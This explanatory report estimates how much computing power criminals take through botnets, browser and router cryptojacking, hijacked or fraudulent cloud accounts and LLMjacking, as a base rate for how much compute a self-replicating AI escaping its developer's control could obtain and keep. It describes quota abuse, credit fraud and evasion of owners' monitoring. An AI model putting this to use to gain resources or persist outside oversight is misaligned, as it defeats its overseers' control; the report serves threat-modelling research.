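# How much computing power criminals already take without paying, and what that implies for access controls

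## What is illicit compute, and why use it as a base rate?

Illicit compute is computing power that someone uses without the owner's consent, or gets from a provider by fraud and never pays for. Criminals have taken it since at least 2009, when Bitcoin made it possible to earn money from a stranger's processor, and more recently they have also taken access to AI models.

Suppose a law or a provider's own rules bar someone from buying computing power, and that person tries to get it anyway. How much could they get, and how long could they keep it? They would face access controls: identity and payment checks, credentials, and quotas, which limit how many machines of a given type one account may run. Testing this directly would be hard, since it would mean stealing from real providers. But criminals already steal computing power, and academics, cloud companies and security firms have documented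 much of what they saw. Their record is the best evidence available, though it is patchy and much of it comes from firms that sell protection against the thefts they count.

AI researchers have a reason of their own to ask. A system that got loose from its developer would need machines to run on, and probably nobody would knowingly sell it any. UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, gives a breakdown of what such a system would have to do. The institute started from the outcome, an AI copying itself across the internet, and worked back to four capabilities:

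- obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- replicating onto compute, meaning that it installs itself on new machines;
- obtaining resources, meaning the money or compute to run the copies;
- persistence, meaning that it keeps those machines without coming back under human control.

The tasks under these headings include opening an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account by getting past simulated email and text-message checks. UK AISI concludes that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but does not assume that a model that passes them all could complete the whole chain. The models of the time passed many of the tasks and failed some. The testers also used imitation cloud providers and payment firms where they could. Crime shows what skilled people get out of real providers, though it is not evidence of an AI's skill. It is relevant to everything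 in the list except the weights.

### The routes, and who pays

The longest-running route is infection, in which an intruder gets malicious software onto somebody else's computer and puts the machine to work. A set of such machines under one operator's remote control is a botnet, and using other people's computing power to mine cryptocurrency is cryptojacking. (Some researchers reserve that word for mining scripts inside web pages, which stop when the visitor leaves.) MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), part of a catalogue that security teams use to classify attacks, lists servers and cloud systems as common targets because they have the most capacity to take, but also includes personal computers. Owners face higher electricity bills and hardware that wears out sooner, according to *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019), a study of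 about 1.2 million malicious samples. Trend Micro, a security company, adds that a hijacked web server may become unreliable and lose its owner customers.

In an account takeover, the intruder uses stolen credentials to get into a real customer's cloud account, and the customer gets the bill. Microsoft puts the compute fees in attacks it observed at more than $300,000, though it is unclear from its wording whether that figure covers one victim or several. The big difference from infection is that the intruder can start new machines, up to the account's quota, instead of using only those the victim already has. Some intruders have had the quota raised as much as a month before using it. The method is still in use. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes an operation that began on 2 November 2025 and relied on stolen AWS credentials.

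A fraudulent account is one that somebody opens under a false identity or with no intention of paying. This includes accounts opened by people who go through one free trial after another. Here the provider bears the cost, as TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* notes. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two versions in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. In "freejacking", criminals mine cryptocurrency on free or limited-time allowances. In "Play and Run", they use a fake or stolen card, run up a bill and abandon it. According to Microsoft, a provider has some chance of spotting free-trial abuse, whereas an intruder inside a legitimate account looks much like the customer.

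LLMjacking, the newest route, means using stolen credentials or exposed servers to run language models at someone else's expense. The term comes from the research team at Sysdig, a cloud security company, according to its article *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*. In *LLMjacking*, Sysdig researcher Brucato (2024) described intruders whose script checked stolen credentials against ten AI services. He thinks they meant to resell the access through a relay that hides the credentials from the buyers. The account's owner pays for the usage and may find the quota used up when they need the model themselves. The thief gets answers from a model that somebody else runs, which is useful to a person whom an AI company has cut off. An AI system looking for somewhere to copy itself would gain much less, because a service that only answers prompts offers no place to install anything.

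According to MITRE ATT&CK, preventive controls cannot easily stop the hijacking of machines or cloud services, because the attacker abuses ordinary features of the system. For example, a thief who gets into a cloud account uses it to start machines, just as the customer would.

### Why so much of the record is about Monero

To mine cryptocurrency, a computer repeatedly feeds a block of transactions, with small variations, through a mathematical function called a hash until the output starts with a required number of zero bits. If *k* zero bits are required, about one guess in 2^*k* succeeds, so each extra bit doubles the work. The number of guesses per second is the hash rate. Only the first miner to succeed earns the reward, so a lone desktop computer has almost no chance of earning it. Miners therefore join pools that split each reward in proportion to the hash rate each member contributed.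 This arrangement is close to ideal for a thief. No guess depends on any other, so the machines need to communicate only with the pool, not with one another. Ten slow machines earn as much as one machine ten times as fast, and when an owner cleans up an infected computer, the operation loses only that computer's future guesses.

Bitcoin mining uses one fixed function, and manufacturers long ago built chips that compute only that function, so ordinary computers can no longer compete. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil queried mining pools about the Bitcoin wallets they had extracted from malware and found that these had earned less than $5,000, while the Monero wallets had earned about $58 million. Monero conceals who pays whom, which suits criminals, but the ability to mine it on ordinary hardware matters at least as much. Its developers wanted people to be able to mine on ordinary processors and,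 according to the blog Alcazarsec, adopted an algorithm called RandomX for that purpose in late 2019. Moneropedia's *RandomX* gives the aim as keeping mining decentralised.

*State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), a review of the algorithm by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that each guess makes the processor run a series of randomly generated programs, eight by default, instead of a fixed function. Each program is generated from the result of the previous one, so a designer cannot build a chip that runs only the easy ones. The programs need floating-point arithmetic, fast on-chip memory and circuitry that predicts which way a program will branch, all of which a general-purpose processor already has and a specialised chip would have to add. Graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, also lose their usual advantage.

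A hijacked office computer can mine Monero reasonably well, so a count of Monero miners is a poor guide to how many AI chips criminals hold. Mining in cloud accounts is a partial exception, because Microsoft finds that intruders there often target graphics processors, which are good at mining certain other currencies. Microsoft also says that cloud mining loses money for anyone who pays for the machines, so people who mine in the cloud at scale are probably not paying for them.

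### Exposed, compromised and used

Counts of illicit compute measure three different things, which are easily confused. Exposed machines are those an intruder could reach, compromised machines are those an intruder has broken into, and used machines are those that did work for the intruder. Only used machines supplied compute to an intruder. They are normally outnumbered by compromised machines, which are in turn far outnumbered by exposed ones.

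The best-known figure for LLMjacking, for example, is Brucato's estimate that it could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. He multiplied a limit of 500,000 tokens (fragments of text) a minute by an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, the 1,440 minutes in a day, and four cloud regions.

500 × $0.016 × 1,440 × 4 = $46,080

That is the most a thief could take from one account by running it nonstop at its quota limits, not a measured loss. The intruders in his case ran no real queries while they were checking what their stolen credentials could do.

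It is easy to make the same mistake with fraudulent accounts. Unit 42 counted more than 130,000 accounts in a single operation, PurpleUrchin, and one of the largest unpaid balances it found was $190. Multiplying the two gives about $25 million, but no evidence supports a total like that. The number of accounts shows how easily the group could open them, not how much computing it got. Unit 42 did not evaluate how well the mining worked, and it suspects that some balances it could not see were much larger than $190, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

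Payments to criminals understate how much computing power they take, because some hijacked machines run without earning anything. Monero's developers changed its earlier mining algorithm in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019, and mining software that isn't updated after such a change keeps using the victim's electricity but produces nothing of value. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found about 28% of campaigns still active after the April change, 11% after October and under 4% after March, although their data ended a month after the March change and some operators may just have been slow to update.

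### Held at one moment, or taken over a year

A count of machines also needs a period. The link between the amount an intruder holds and the amount they take is simple when the operation is steady:

machines held at one moment = machines captured per day × days the intruder keeps each one

The last term is the holding time, or how long an intruder keeps a captured machine. A hypothetical intruder who captures 100 machines a day and loses each one after 10 days holds 1,000 machines at any moment but compromises 36,500 over a year. A reader who sees only the yearly figure will picture an operation about 36 times larger than the intruder could run at once.

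Which figure matters depends on what the stolen machines are used for. A thief mining cryptocurrency earns from the total computing done over the year, however it is spread out. A job that needs many machines working together depends on how many the intruder controls at once and whether the intruder can keep them long enough to finish.

Real counts seldom come with this information. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the wallets behind the most profitable campaign in their data to the large pools, and one pool operator told them that 5,352 and 8,099 different internet addresses had mined for two of those wallets. These counts don't show how many addresses were connected at once. They also don't show the number of machines, since a whole office can share one address and a home computer may go through several. The two wallets had mined 362.6 and 1,283.7 monero, or roughly 0.07 and 0.16 per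 address, so the amount per address was more than twice as high for one wallet as for the other, even within the same campaign. Perhaps the machines behind the richer wallet were faster, stayed infected longer, or mined when mining was easier.

### Choosing the comparison

A base rate is how often, or how much, something has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters start from it and then adjust for whatever is unusual about the current case. To estimate whether a new restaurant will last five years, a forecaster would start with the share of restaurants that do. The cases treated as comparable are called the reference class, and choosing it is usually the hard part.

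The choice of reference class greatly affects estimates of illicit compute. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could see payments to 2,235 Monero campaigns. The average campaign earned about 330 monero, but 2,013 of them earned less than 100 each. The ten largest earned 441,305 between them, about 60% of the total, and one campaign alone earned 163,756. The many small campaigns are the right class for estimating what an ordinary criminal gets. A determined adversary with skill and patience has more in common with the top ten, so the largest campaign on record is probably a better starting point than the typical one for estimating what such an adversary could get.

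Investigators also miss a lot of illicit compute. TechRadar reported an early count of the PurpleUrchin operation that included about 2,000 accounts on Heroku, a platform for hosting applications. Unit 42 later analysed more than 250 GB of the operation's data and found 100,723 Heroku accounts, about fifty times as many. Not every published figure is that far short, but because investigators miss some crime, a base rate built from detected crime is more likely to be too low than too high.

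Motive is a bigger difficulty. Criminals take computing power to make money, so they have no reason to take another machine if it would earn too little to justify the effort. Somebody who wanted the computing itself could accept a lower return, and might take more than any miner has. But mining tolerates poor hardware about as well as any computing job does, so a botnet that mines well may be useless for running a large AI model. The estimate should therefore go up for motive and down, possibly by a great deal, for hardware. A base rate counted in machines is of little use until someone has sorted the machines by what they could run.

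## How much computing power do hijacked computers and devices supply?

The most reliable estimate is that hijacked computers had mined about 4.4% of all the Monero in existence by April 2019. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil calculated this by adding up what mining pools had paid to criminals' wallets, so it reflects machines that criminals used, not just ones they compromised. The estimate is more than seven years old, but more recent measurements tend to cover single operations. For the very large botnets, the best-known number is usually a count of devices, which is a bad guide to computing power.

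### Counting coins instead of machines

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil began with about 4.5 million files from malware collections, dating back to 2007. They kept about 1.2 million, generally those that at least ten antivirus products flagged as malicious and that showed signs of mining, such as contact with a known pool. Mining software has to send its pool an identifier for the recipient of the earnings, so the researchers examined the files' code and their behavior in an isolated test environment to find these identifiers. They found 16,050, mostly wallet addresses and email addresses.

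One criminal may use hundreds of files and several wallets, so the researchers had to work out which belonged together. They linked two files if both paid the same wallet, were installed by the same program, came from the same download address, or reached their pool through the same disguised domain name. They counted everything connected by a chain of such links as one campaign. The highest-earning campaign had 66 files and seven wallets.

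Monero hides who pays whom, but many pools publish how much they have paid to each wallet. The researchers queried the main pools about every wallet over the ten months to April 2019. Payments to the 2,235 campaigns came to 740,927 monero, or 4.37% of the coins then in circulation. The researchers valued these coins at $58 million, using the exchange rates on the days of payment where they could get them. The number of coins is more reliable than the dollar value because nobody knows whether or when the criminals sold them.

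A miner's share of new coins is roughly its share of the network's computing power at the time, so the computing needed to mine a coin varies. The network issues coins on a schedule regardless of how many machines are mining, and in 2014, when few people mined Monero, a modest number of machines could collect many coins. One campaign in the top ten mined 32,886 monero from September 2014 onwards, worth only $53,000 at the time. Another mined fewer, 22,520, but started in June 2016 and made about $5 million. Four of the top ten earned less than $100,000 each. Some of the top campaigns probably ranked high because they started early, and may have used less computing power than campaigns ranked below them.

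Most campaigns were small and short-lived, as the breakdown by Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil shows:

| Monero mined | Campaigns | Lasted under a year | Lasted four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 69.6% | 0% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 11.0% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 0% | 53.3% |

The top ten campaigns earned more than all the others combined. The other five in the highest band mined at least 10,000 monero each, so the fifteen together must have taken at least about two-thirds of the total. The paper reports that 99% of campaigns earned under 100 monero, but its table gives 90%.

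Ready-made Monero-mining malware sold for an average of $35 on the criminal forums that the researchers studied, which helps explain why there are so many small campaigns. The successful campaigns differed mainly in how long they lasted, and they did not always need enormous botnets. One campaign, which the researchers named USA-138, mined at least 7,242 monero, and they saw a little over 13,000 internet addresses working for its most active wallet. Forum users recommended botnets of fewer than 2,000 machines, to balance earnings against the risk of being banned by a mining pool.

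The 741,000 monero is a lower bound. Some pools don't publish payments, so the researchers had to leave out the earnings of 4,980 email accounts they found at one such pool, minergate. Their ten-antivirus rule also excludes malware that few products recognise, so it is most likely to miss the best-hidden operations. One campaign earned 23,300 monero although the researchers had only six of its files. Either those six infected a very large number of computers or antivirus companies never saw the rest. The total also excludes mining inside web pages. It could include monero that criminals mined with their own computers into the same wallets, but the researchers think this is unlikely.

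The concentration of coins among operators is less certain than the total number of coins, because mistakes in linking activity to operators affect only the concentration. If several criminals rented the same infrastructure and nobody had publicly identified it as a rental service, the linking method could merge them into one campaign and make the biggest operators look bigger than they were. It could also miss a link and split one operator into several.

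The 4.37% is best treated as a historical figure, because it is a running total since 2014 rather than the criminals' share of mining in a particular month. Monero has since switched to RandomX and now issues far fewer coins each day. Estimating today's share would require repeating the work with current malware and payments.

### Mining in visitors' browsers

In the autumn of 2017 a German company called Coinhive released a script that made visitors' computers mine Monero for as long as they had a web page open. Coinhive kept 30% of the coins and passed the rest to whoever had installed the script. The company offered it to website owners as an alternative to advertising. This was legitimate if visitors agreed, but many owners did not ask them, including The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site that began using the script within days of its launch. Criminals also planted the script on other people's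 sites.

Bijmans, Booij and Doerr (2019), in *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich*, looked for organised campaigns behind these scripts. Around the new year of 2019, their software visited about 1.77 million websites, taken from three lists of popular sites and a search for known mining code, and found 10,100 that mined without consent. The researchers grouped sites that sent their coins to the same account or shared other infrastructure, and found 204 campaigns that together covered 57% of the mining sites. The largest had 987 sites, all of which used the publishing software WordPress with add-ons or themes containing the same malicious file.

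Those 10,100 sites came from a list that the researchers had designed to catch miners, so they do not show how common mining without consent was. In a random sample of 48.9 million domains, the researchers found it on 5,190, or 0.011%. The rate was about six times higher among the million most popular sites, at 0.065%, probably because criminals prefer sites with more visitors.

A visitor supplies very little computing. Bijmans (2019), in *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich*, a master's thesis from the same project, used a figure of 25 hashes a second for the average visitor. He based it on measurements by Konoth and colleagues, who got about 40 a second from desktop computers and 15 from phones. He also assumed visits of six seconds, which he considered very cautious, since visits to the 10,000 most popular websites last 293 seconds on average. These numbers allow a comparison with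 a computer that never stops:

- a six-second visit gives 25 × 6 = 150 hashes;
- a desktop browser mining all day gives 40.5 × 86,400, or about 3.5 million hashes;
- so it takes roughly 23,000 six-second visits to match one desktop for a day, or about 480 visits of average length.

Bijmans and colleagues estimated from a sample of one large network operator's traffic that Coinhive's servers received about 32 million connections a day in mid-2018. If each connection was one visit, Coinhive had the equivalent of only 1,400 to 67,000 desktop browsers mining nonstop, depending on which of the two visit lengths is more accurate. This calculation is very rough and leaves out any traffic that the operator did not carry.

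Estimates of earnings also suggest that mining on websites was the smaller business. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that infected computers earned an average of 13,700 monero a month over four and a half years. They compare this with estimates for browser mining of about 750 a month in 2018, by Konoth and colleagues, and about 1,270, by Rüth and colleagues. The comparison somewhat overstates the lead of infected computers, because Monero issued more coins a month in its early years. The browser figures are also weaker evidence, since they depend on guesses about how many people visited each site, for how long and on what device. The figure for infected computers comes from mining pools' records of actual payments.

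On 26 February 2019 Coinhive announced that it would close because Monero's price and hash rate had fallen. Mining stopped after 8 March, and the rest of the service was due to end by late April. Bijmans and colleagues kept revisiting the sites they had identified and found that few got a new miner, although competing services were available. They take this to suggest that website owners had not installed many of the scripts themselves. It also suggests that much of this mining happened only because one company had made it easy.

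### The hijacked routers

In 2018 criminals reached many more browsers than they could by hacking websites one at a time. They exploited a flaw in MikroTik routers and set the routers to insert a mining script into unencrypted web pages on their way to the user. The script made users' browsers mine for the criminals even though nobody had tampered with the websites themselves.

Bijmans followed the attack from July 2018 to April 2019 using internet-wide scans and traffic records, in research also published as the conference paper *Just the Tip of the Iceberg* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, 2019). He counted about 1.45 million routers that criminals had infected at some point, roughly 70% of all the MikroTik devices in use. At the peak, on 19 December 2018, they controlled 460,618 at once. The total is about three times the peak because owners kept repairing routers while criminals kept infecting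 new ones.

Both numbers are counts of routers, which did no mining themselves. They passed the script to the computers and phones behind them, and those devices did the mining, although the criminals had not broken into them. A home router serves a few dozen people at most, while a router at an internet provider can serve a great many, so the criminals' estimated earnings had little to do with how many routers they held. The mining account with the largest network had up to 167,182 routers at once and made about $84,000 a month. Another account never had more than 26,122 and made about $181,000 a month. Six of the ten most lucrative routers were in Iraq, which ranked far below the top countries in number of MikroTik devices.

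Bijmans estimated these earnings by multiplying the number of web connections through the routers by the length of a visit, the hash rate and the price of Monero. By his estimate, the ten highest-earning accounts together made just over $1 million a month. At the average price he used, $92.20, that is about 11,300 monero, not far below the monthly average of 13,700 for all the infected computers in the malware study combined.

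The estimate is less reliable than the malware figure because it does not come from payment records. He calls it conservative, and his assumption of six seconds per visit certainly is. But he counts every connection as a separate visit, and browsers often open several connections to load one page, so the true number of visits may be much smaller. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

In late January 2019 the number of infected routers dropped from 440,254 to 67,934 within three days. Bijmans looked for a coordinated clean-up that could explain the drop and found none. That May, Malwarebytes' *Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era* (2019) described router mining as greatly reduced but still going.

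### What recent operations earn

Criminals still use malware to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *Cryptominers' Anatomy*, an analysis by Akamai, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, describes a huge spike in malicious mining in 2023 that continued into 2024. It finds that the typical operation still works much as it did ten years earlier, with noisy, untargeted attacks on home computers and cloud machines. One attacker Akamai traced had been active since at least June 2018 and averaged 300 monero a year, worth $45,000 at the $150 price Akamai used.

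A smaller operation was still running in 2026. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* describes a single operator, active since at least late 2023, who disguises malware as ordinary software to get people to install it. The researchers extracted four wallet addresses from the malware and looked them up on the mining pools' public pages. The wallets had received 27.88 monero, or about $9,400. At the time of the check, they had 14 active workers and were earning about 0.047 monero a day, or roughly $16. A worker is whatever reports to the pool as one machine, so there may have been more than 14 computers. The operator also earns commissions by sending victims to pages where they complete surveys or sign up for services.

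Monero now issues 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or 432 a day. Judging by its earnings, the operation that Elastic Security Labs tracked was doing about 0.01% of the network's mining. An attacker earning 300 monero a year at today's rate of issue would be doing about 0.2%.

However, coin totals from different years are not directly comparable, because mining used to produce more monero each day. About 17 million monero existed in April 2019, five years after the launch, an average of 9,300 new coins a day and more than twenty times the current rate. The fake-installer operator's 28 monero would put him in the lowest band of the 2019 table. The same share of mining for the same length of time during those first five years would have brought in about 600 monero on average, which would put him in the next band up.

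These two cases are not enough to estimate how much computing power criminals take through mining malware today. In the 2019 data, ten campaigns out of 2,235 accounted for most of the coins, so two campaigns picked at random would almost certainly have included none of the ten. The attacker Akamai describes is evidence that a fairly successful operation can continue for years, but we can't infer from that case how much computing power the largest operators hold now.

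### Botnets with millions of devices

The largest recent botnets, including 911 S5, BadBox 2.0, Aisuru and Kimwolf, contained millions of devices, far more than any of the mining campaigns above. If each device were a decent computer, they would supply an enormous amount of computing power. But their operators mainly sold the use of victims' internet connections. Some rented out home internet addresses so that a customer's traffic would seem to come from an ordinary household. Others offered to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

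BadBox 2.0 and Kimwolf consisted largely of cheap Android devices such as television boxes, and Aisuru largely of devices such as home routers and cameras. A television box has a weak processor, so it would earn very little from mining, but its internet address is about as useful to a customer as that of an expensive gaming computer in the house next door. An operator with a million such boxes would probably earn more by selling their internet connections than by mining.

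A botnet known for selling its devices' internet connections may also have had computing power to offer, because the same devices can carry mining infections. At the end of his study, Bijmans found about 1,500 hijacked routers still relaying other people's traffic, and this kind of relay appeared only on routers that also had a mining infection.

A count of devices also does not measure how much of the day they can work without the owner noticing, which limits the computing power that even a good computer supplies. The mining malware that Elastic Security Labs examined checks every second whether the owner has opened a tool that would reveal it, and shuts the miner down if so.

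Unlike the other three botnets, 911 S5 was made up of Windows computers, whose owners had installed free software for private browsing without knowing what came with it. Its operator sold the computers' internet addresses, but a criminal could also have used the machines for computing, at least for jobs that, like mining, split into small independent pieces. Its size is therefore the best indication among the four of how much general-purpose computing power a criminal could have used.

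## How much do criminals take through cloud accounts?

One man using stolen identities took about $5.4 million of cloud computing within a few months. No reliable estimate seems to exist of the total criminals take through cloud accounts, since providers seldom publish their losses. The best evidence comes from court cases, investigations by security companies, and Google's reports on break-ins. These sources show roughly how much one thief can take, but not how many thieves there are.

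A thief with a cloud account, unlike someone who runs a botnet, can pick powerful machines from the provider's catalogue, so a single account may be worth more than thousands of infected devices.

### Inside a customer's account

In a campaign that AWS discovered in November 2025, an intruder used stolen credentials that carried roughly the powers of an administrator. The intruder ran automated scripts to check how many machines each account's quota allowed and whether the credentials could be used to start them. According to AWS, cryptocurrency miners were running within 10 minutes of the break-in.

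The intruder then set up 14 scaling groups. A scaling group is a standing order to the provider to keep a certain number of machines running and to add more, up to a maximum, if the customer's settings call for them. Each group asked for 20 machines and had a maximum of 999:

- 14 × 20 = 280 machines requested;
- 14 × 999 = 13,986 machines as the nominal ceiling.

Neither number is a count of machines that ran. The ceiling is just a setting that is free to raise, and the real limit was the account's quota. If a victim's quota allowed 100 machines, the intruder would get only 100, however high the ceiling was set. AWS found that the intruder used up the quota available to the scaling groups, then started more machines directly to use up the rest. AWS has not published how many machines ran, how many customers the intruder hit or what their bills came to.

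The intruder used some of the groups to request spot machines with graphics processors or other chips suited to AI. Spot machines are spare ones that AWS rents out at a discount and can take back at short notice. The intruder used the other groups to request ordinary machines through the standard service. Each kind of rental has its own quota, so the intruder could get more computing power from the same account by using both.

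The intruder also used a second AWS service, which runs containers (programs packaged with everything they need). In some attacks the intruder created more than 50 clusters, or groups of containers. In the example that AWS published, the intruder requested ten containers with 16 virtual processors each. If 50 clusters had each received the same order in full, the total would have been 8,000 virtual processors, but this figure is again based on a request, not on measured use.

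Machines downloaded the container with the mining software more than 100,000 times, which is the closest thing to a usage figure. This count is a poor guide to the number of victims or machines, because one machine may download a container many times and anybody could download this one, including people who were not AWS customers.

A small business may have a quota of a few dozen machines, while a company that does a lot of computing may have one in the thousands, so what an intruder gets from an account takeover depends heavily on whose credentials they stole. The best dollar figure for account takeovers is still Microsoft's figure of more than $300,000 in compute fees. The largest known frauds with false identities were more than ten times that size.

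### Getting a provider to extend credit

Charles Parks took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two large cloud providers between January and August 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He opened many accounts under different names and company affiliations, some with email addresses from two companies he ran.

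Parks then talked the providers into giving him more than a new customer would normally get and letting him pay later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case* (2024). He falsely told one of them that he was building a global online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. When the providers asked about his unusual usage and growing debts, he put them off.

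The delayed bills probably mattered as much as the higher limits. A quota restricts how many machines a customer can run at once, and the payment terms affect how long the customer can run them before the provider notices it isn't being paid. Parks got both relaxed, and the amount of computing he took depended on the number of machines multiplied by the time he ran them.

He seems to have found it fairly easy. In a 2022 video, he said he had spent the first ten days of the previous year writing "a really nice crypto script" and had not worked for the rest of that year. He was promoting himself as a cryptocurrency expert at the time, so he may have exaggerated. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The judge also ordered him to give up $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and postponed deciding how much he must repay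 the providers.

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, took more than Parks in less time. In 2017 he forged American driving licences for users of a criminal forum in exchange for the personal details of 70 people, including a co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. He took over the co-founder's credit card account and opened an AWS account in the man's name. Between November 2017 and January 2018, Ho got about $5.2 million of computing from AWS and roughly $250,000 more from Google, as The Star (2022) reported from his sentencing.

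AWS kept supplying Ho even after he failed to pay a bill of $1.8 million. It suspended the account in January 2018, after repeated emails asking for payment had failed, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024). American prosecutors described methods much like those of Parks. They alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (2019) that Ho tricked providers into raising his limits and deferring his bills, and that he was briefly one of AWS's largest customers by data usage. The victim's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud, and the providers later refunded the money. A Singapore court sentenced Ho to ten years in prison for these offences and several others.

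Ho averaged at least $56,000 or so of AWS computing for each day he used it during those three months, while Parks averaged about $14,000 a day over his eight months. The identity Ho stole may explain much of the difference. A provider would not be surprised if a rich video game executive needed a great many computers, and might not want to offend him over a late payment. Ho tried the same scheme on AWS with another man's details and got only $21 of computing, though it is unclear why.

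Parks and Ho probably got far more than most people who open fraudulent accounts, because prosecutors tend to bring charges in the larger cases. Others may have taken more without getting caught. Both frauds were over by the end of 2021, and providers may since have become more careful about raising limits for customers who have not paid. The cases are good evidence of what one person could get from the largest providers at the time, but weaker evidence of what one could get now.

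### Thousands of small accounts

The PurpleUrchin group used automated methods to open more than 130,000 accounts, many on free trials, rather than taking a lot from a few. If each account had run up $190, one of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found, the group would have needed about 18,400 accounts to match what Parks took and about 28,400 to match Ho. It had enough accounts to do either, but only if a large fraction of them ran up a balance that size. Since Unit 42 could not see every balance, it is hard to say whether the group took more than Parks or much less.

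Other groups have collected free computing in similar ways. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons* (2021) describes one that used Google's machines to inflate the view counts of YouTube videos. The attackers used free trials, start-up credits claimed for fake companies, and Google's free projects for software developers. When Google's abuse team acted against the group, it quickly moved to projects on Qwiklabs, a training platform, where the team had to start again. Every free offer seems to be a potential source for such groups, so a provider that closes one may only push them to another.

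Mining and faking video views work almost as well when spread over thousands of accounts. But for a job that needs many machines working closely together, a single account like Ho's would be far more useful than 28,400 trial accounts with the same total value. Keeping that many accounts open would also take work.

### What the victim pays and what the thief earns

Stolen cloud computing costs the victim much more than it earns the thief. In Parks's case, the providers supplied at least $3.50 of computing for each dollar of cryptocurrency he mined.

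Ho mined 1,468 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and sold 203 of them for around 350,000 Singapore dollars, or about 1,720 each. At that price, all his ether would have been worth about 2.5 million Singapore dollars. The computing was worth about 7.5 million, a ratio of roughly 3 to 1. This ratio is only approximate because the price of ether moved a great deal in those months and, according to the American indictment, he mined other currencies too.

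The best-known estimate is much higher. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) estimated that a cloud attacker called TeamTNT cost its victims more than $430,000 and earned just over $8,100 in cryptocurrency, or about $53 in costs for every dollar earned.

| Case | Computing taken | Value of coins mined | Cost per $1 mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2017–18 | $5.4 million | about $1.8 million | about $3 |
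| Parks, 2021 | over $3.5 million | nearly $1 million | about $3.50 |
| TeamTNT | over $430,000 | over $8,100 | about $53 |

TeamTNT is by far the best-documented attacker specialising in cloud systems, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that published part of Sysdig's analysis. It often claimed its attacks publicly and may have been only one person. The total Sysdig traced to it is about an eighth of what Parks took, so the attackers who get the most attention are not necessarily those who take the most. However, Sysdig could count only the coins it could link to TeamTNT, and the real total may be much larger.

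The $53 is also less reliable than the figures from the two court cases. In its press release, Sysdig (2022) described the $430,000 as the cloud bill for an attacker to generate $8,100. That suggests the company estimated the price of mining the coins on rented machines rather than adding up real invoices. If so, missing some of TeamTNT's coins would make both totals too low without changing the ratio much, but the ratio would depend on which rented machine Sysdig chose. Sysdig also sells cloud security, so it has a reason to prefer a large number.

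Even so, a big gap between the cases is plausible. Ho and Parks could choose their machines, and both mined ether, which graphics processors mined well, when its price was high. TeamTNT attacked the whole internet more or less indiscriminately and had to use the machines it found. A thief today could not repeat what Ho and Parks did, because Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Ratios for cloud mining are therefore probably worse for the thief now than the 3 or 3.5 in the court cases, though how much worse depends on the machines and on the prices of the coins that can still be mined.

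These ratios affect how much computing a thief wants to take. A miner who pays for machines stops when an hour of computing costs more than the coins it produces are worth. A thief doesn't pay, so another machine is worth taking if it earns anything and adds little risk of discovery. To make $50,000, a thief would need to take $175,000 of computing at Parks's ratio, or about $2.65 million at TeamTNT's. If the price of a coin halves, a thief who wants the same income has to take twice as much computing.

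This has a limit, because at some point the income no longer justifies the trouble. Coinhive, which also used other people's computers, shut down after Monero's price and hash rate fell. A worse ratio could therefore lead some thieves to give up and the rest to take more, and it is hard to know in advance which effect would be larger.

Someone who wants the computing itself saves up to a dollar for every dollar of computing stolen, whereas a miner gets about 30 cents at Parks's ratio and 2 cents at TeamTNT's. That person's incentive to steal a given machine could therefore be between 3 and 53 times as strong as a miner's.

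A determined adversary would not necessarily get 53 times as much. The intruder in the AWS campaign was only mining and still used up the whole quota, so a more motivated intruder could not have run any more machines in the same accounts. Extra motivation would help mainly with tasks that take patience, such as stealing more credentials, targeting customers with large quotas, or spending months building up a fake company that a provider would trust with a high limit. Parks got higher limits partly by inventing a training company, apparently without much effort.

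### How often a break-in leads to mining

Google has reported several times on what intruders do after they get into cloud systems. The share that mined cryptocurrency was 86% in its 2021 figures and 59% in its early 2024 figures, and later charts have no category for mining. These figures are weak evidence of a decline because Google changed what it was counting between reports and gave a sample size only once.

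| Period | What Google counted | Sample | Share mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Compromised machines on Google Cloud | 50 | 86% |
| July–December 2023 | Intrusions | Not published | 65% |
| January–June 2024 | Intrusions | Not published | 58.8% |
| July–December 2024 | What intruders did after getting in | Not published | No mining category |
| July–December 2025 | Incidents that Google's Mandiant division handled, on any provider's cloud | Not published | No mining category |

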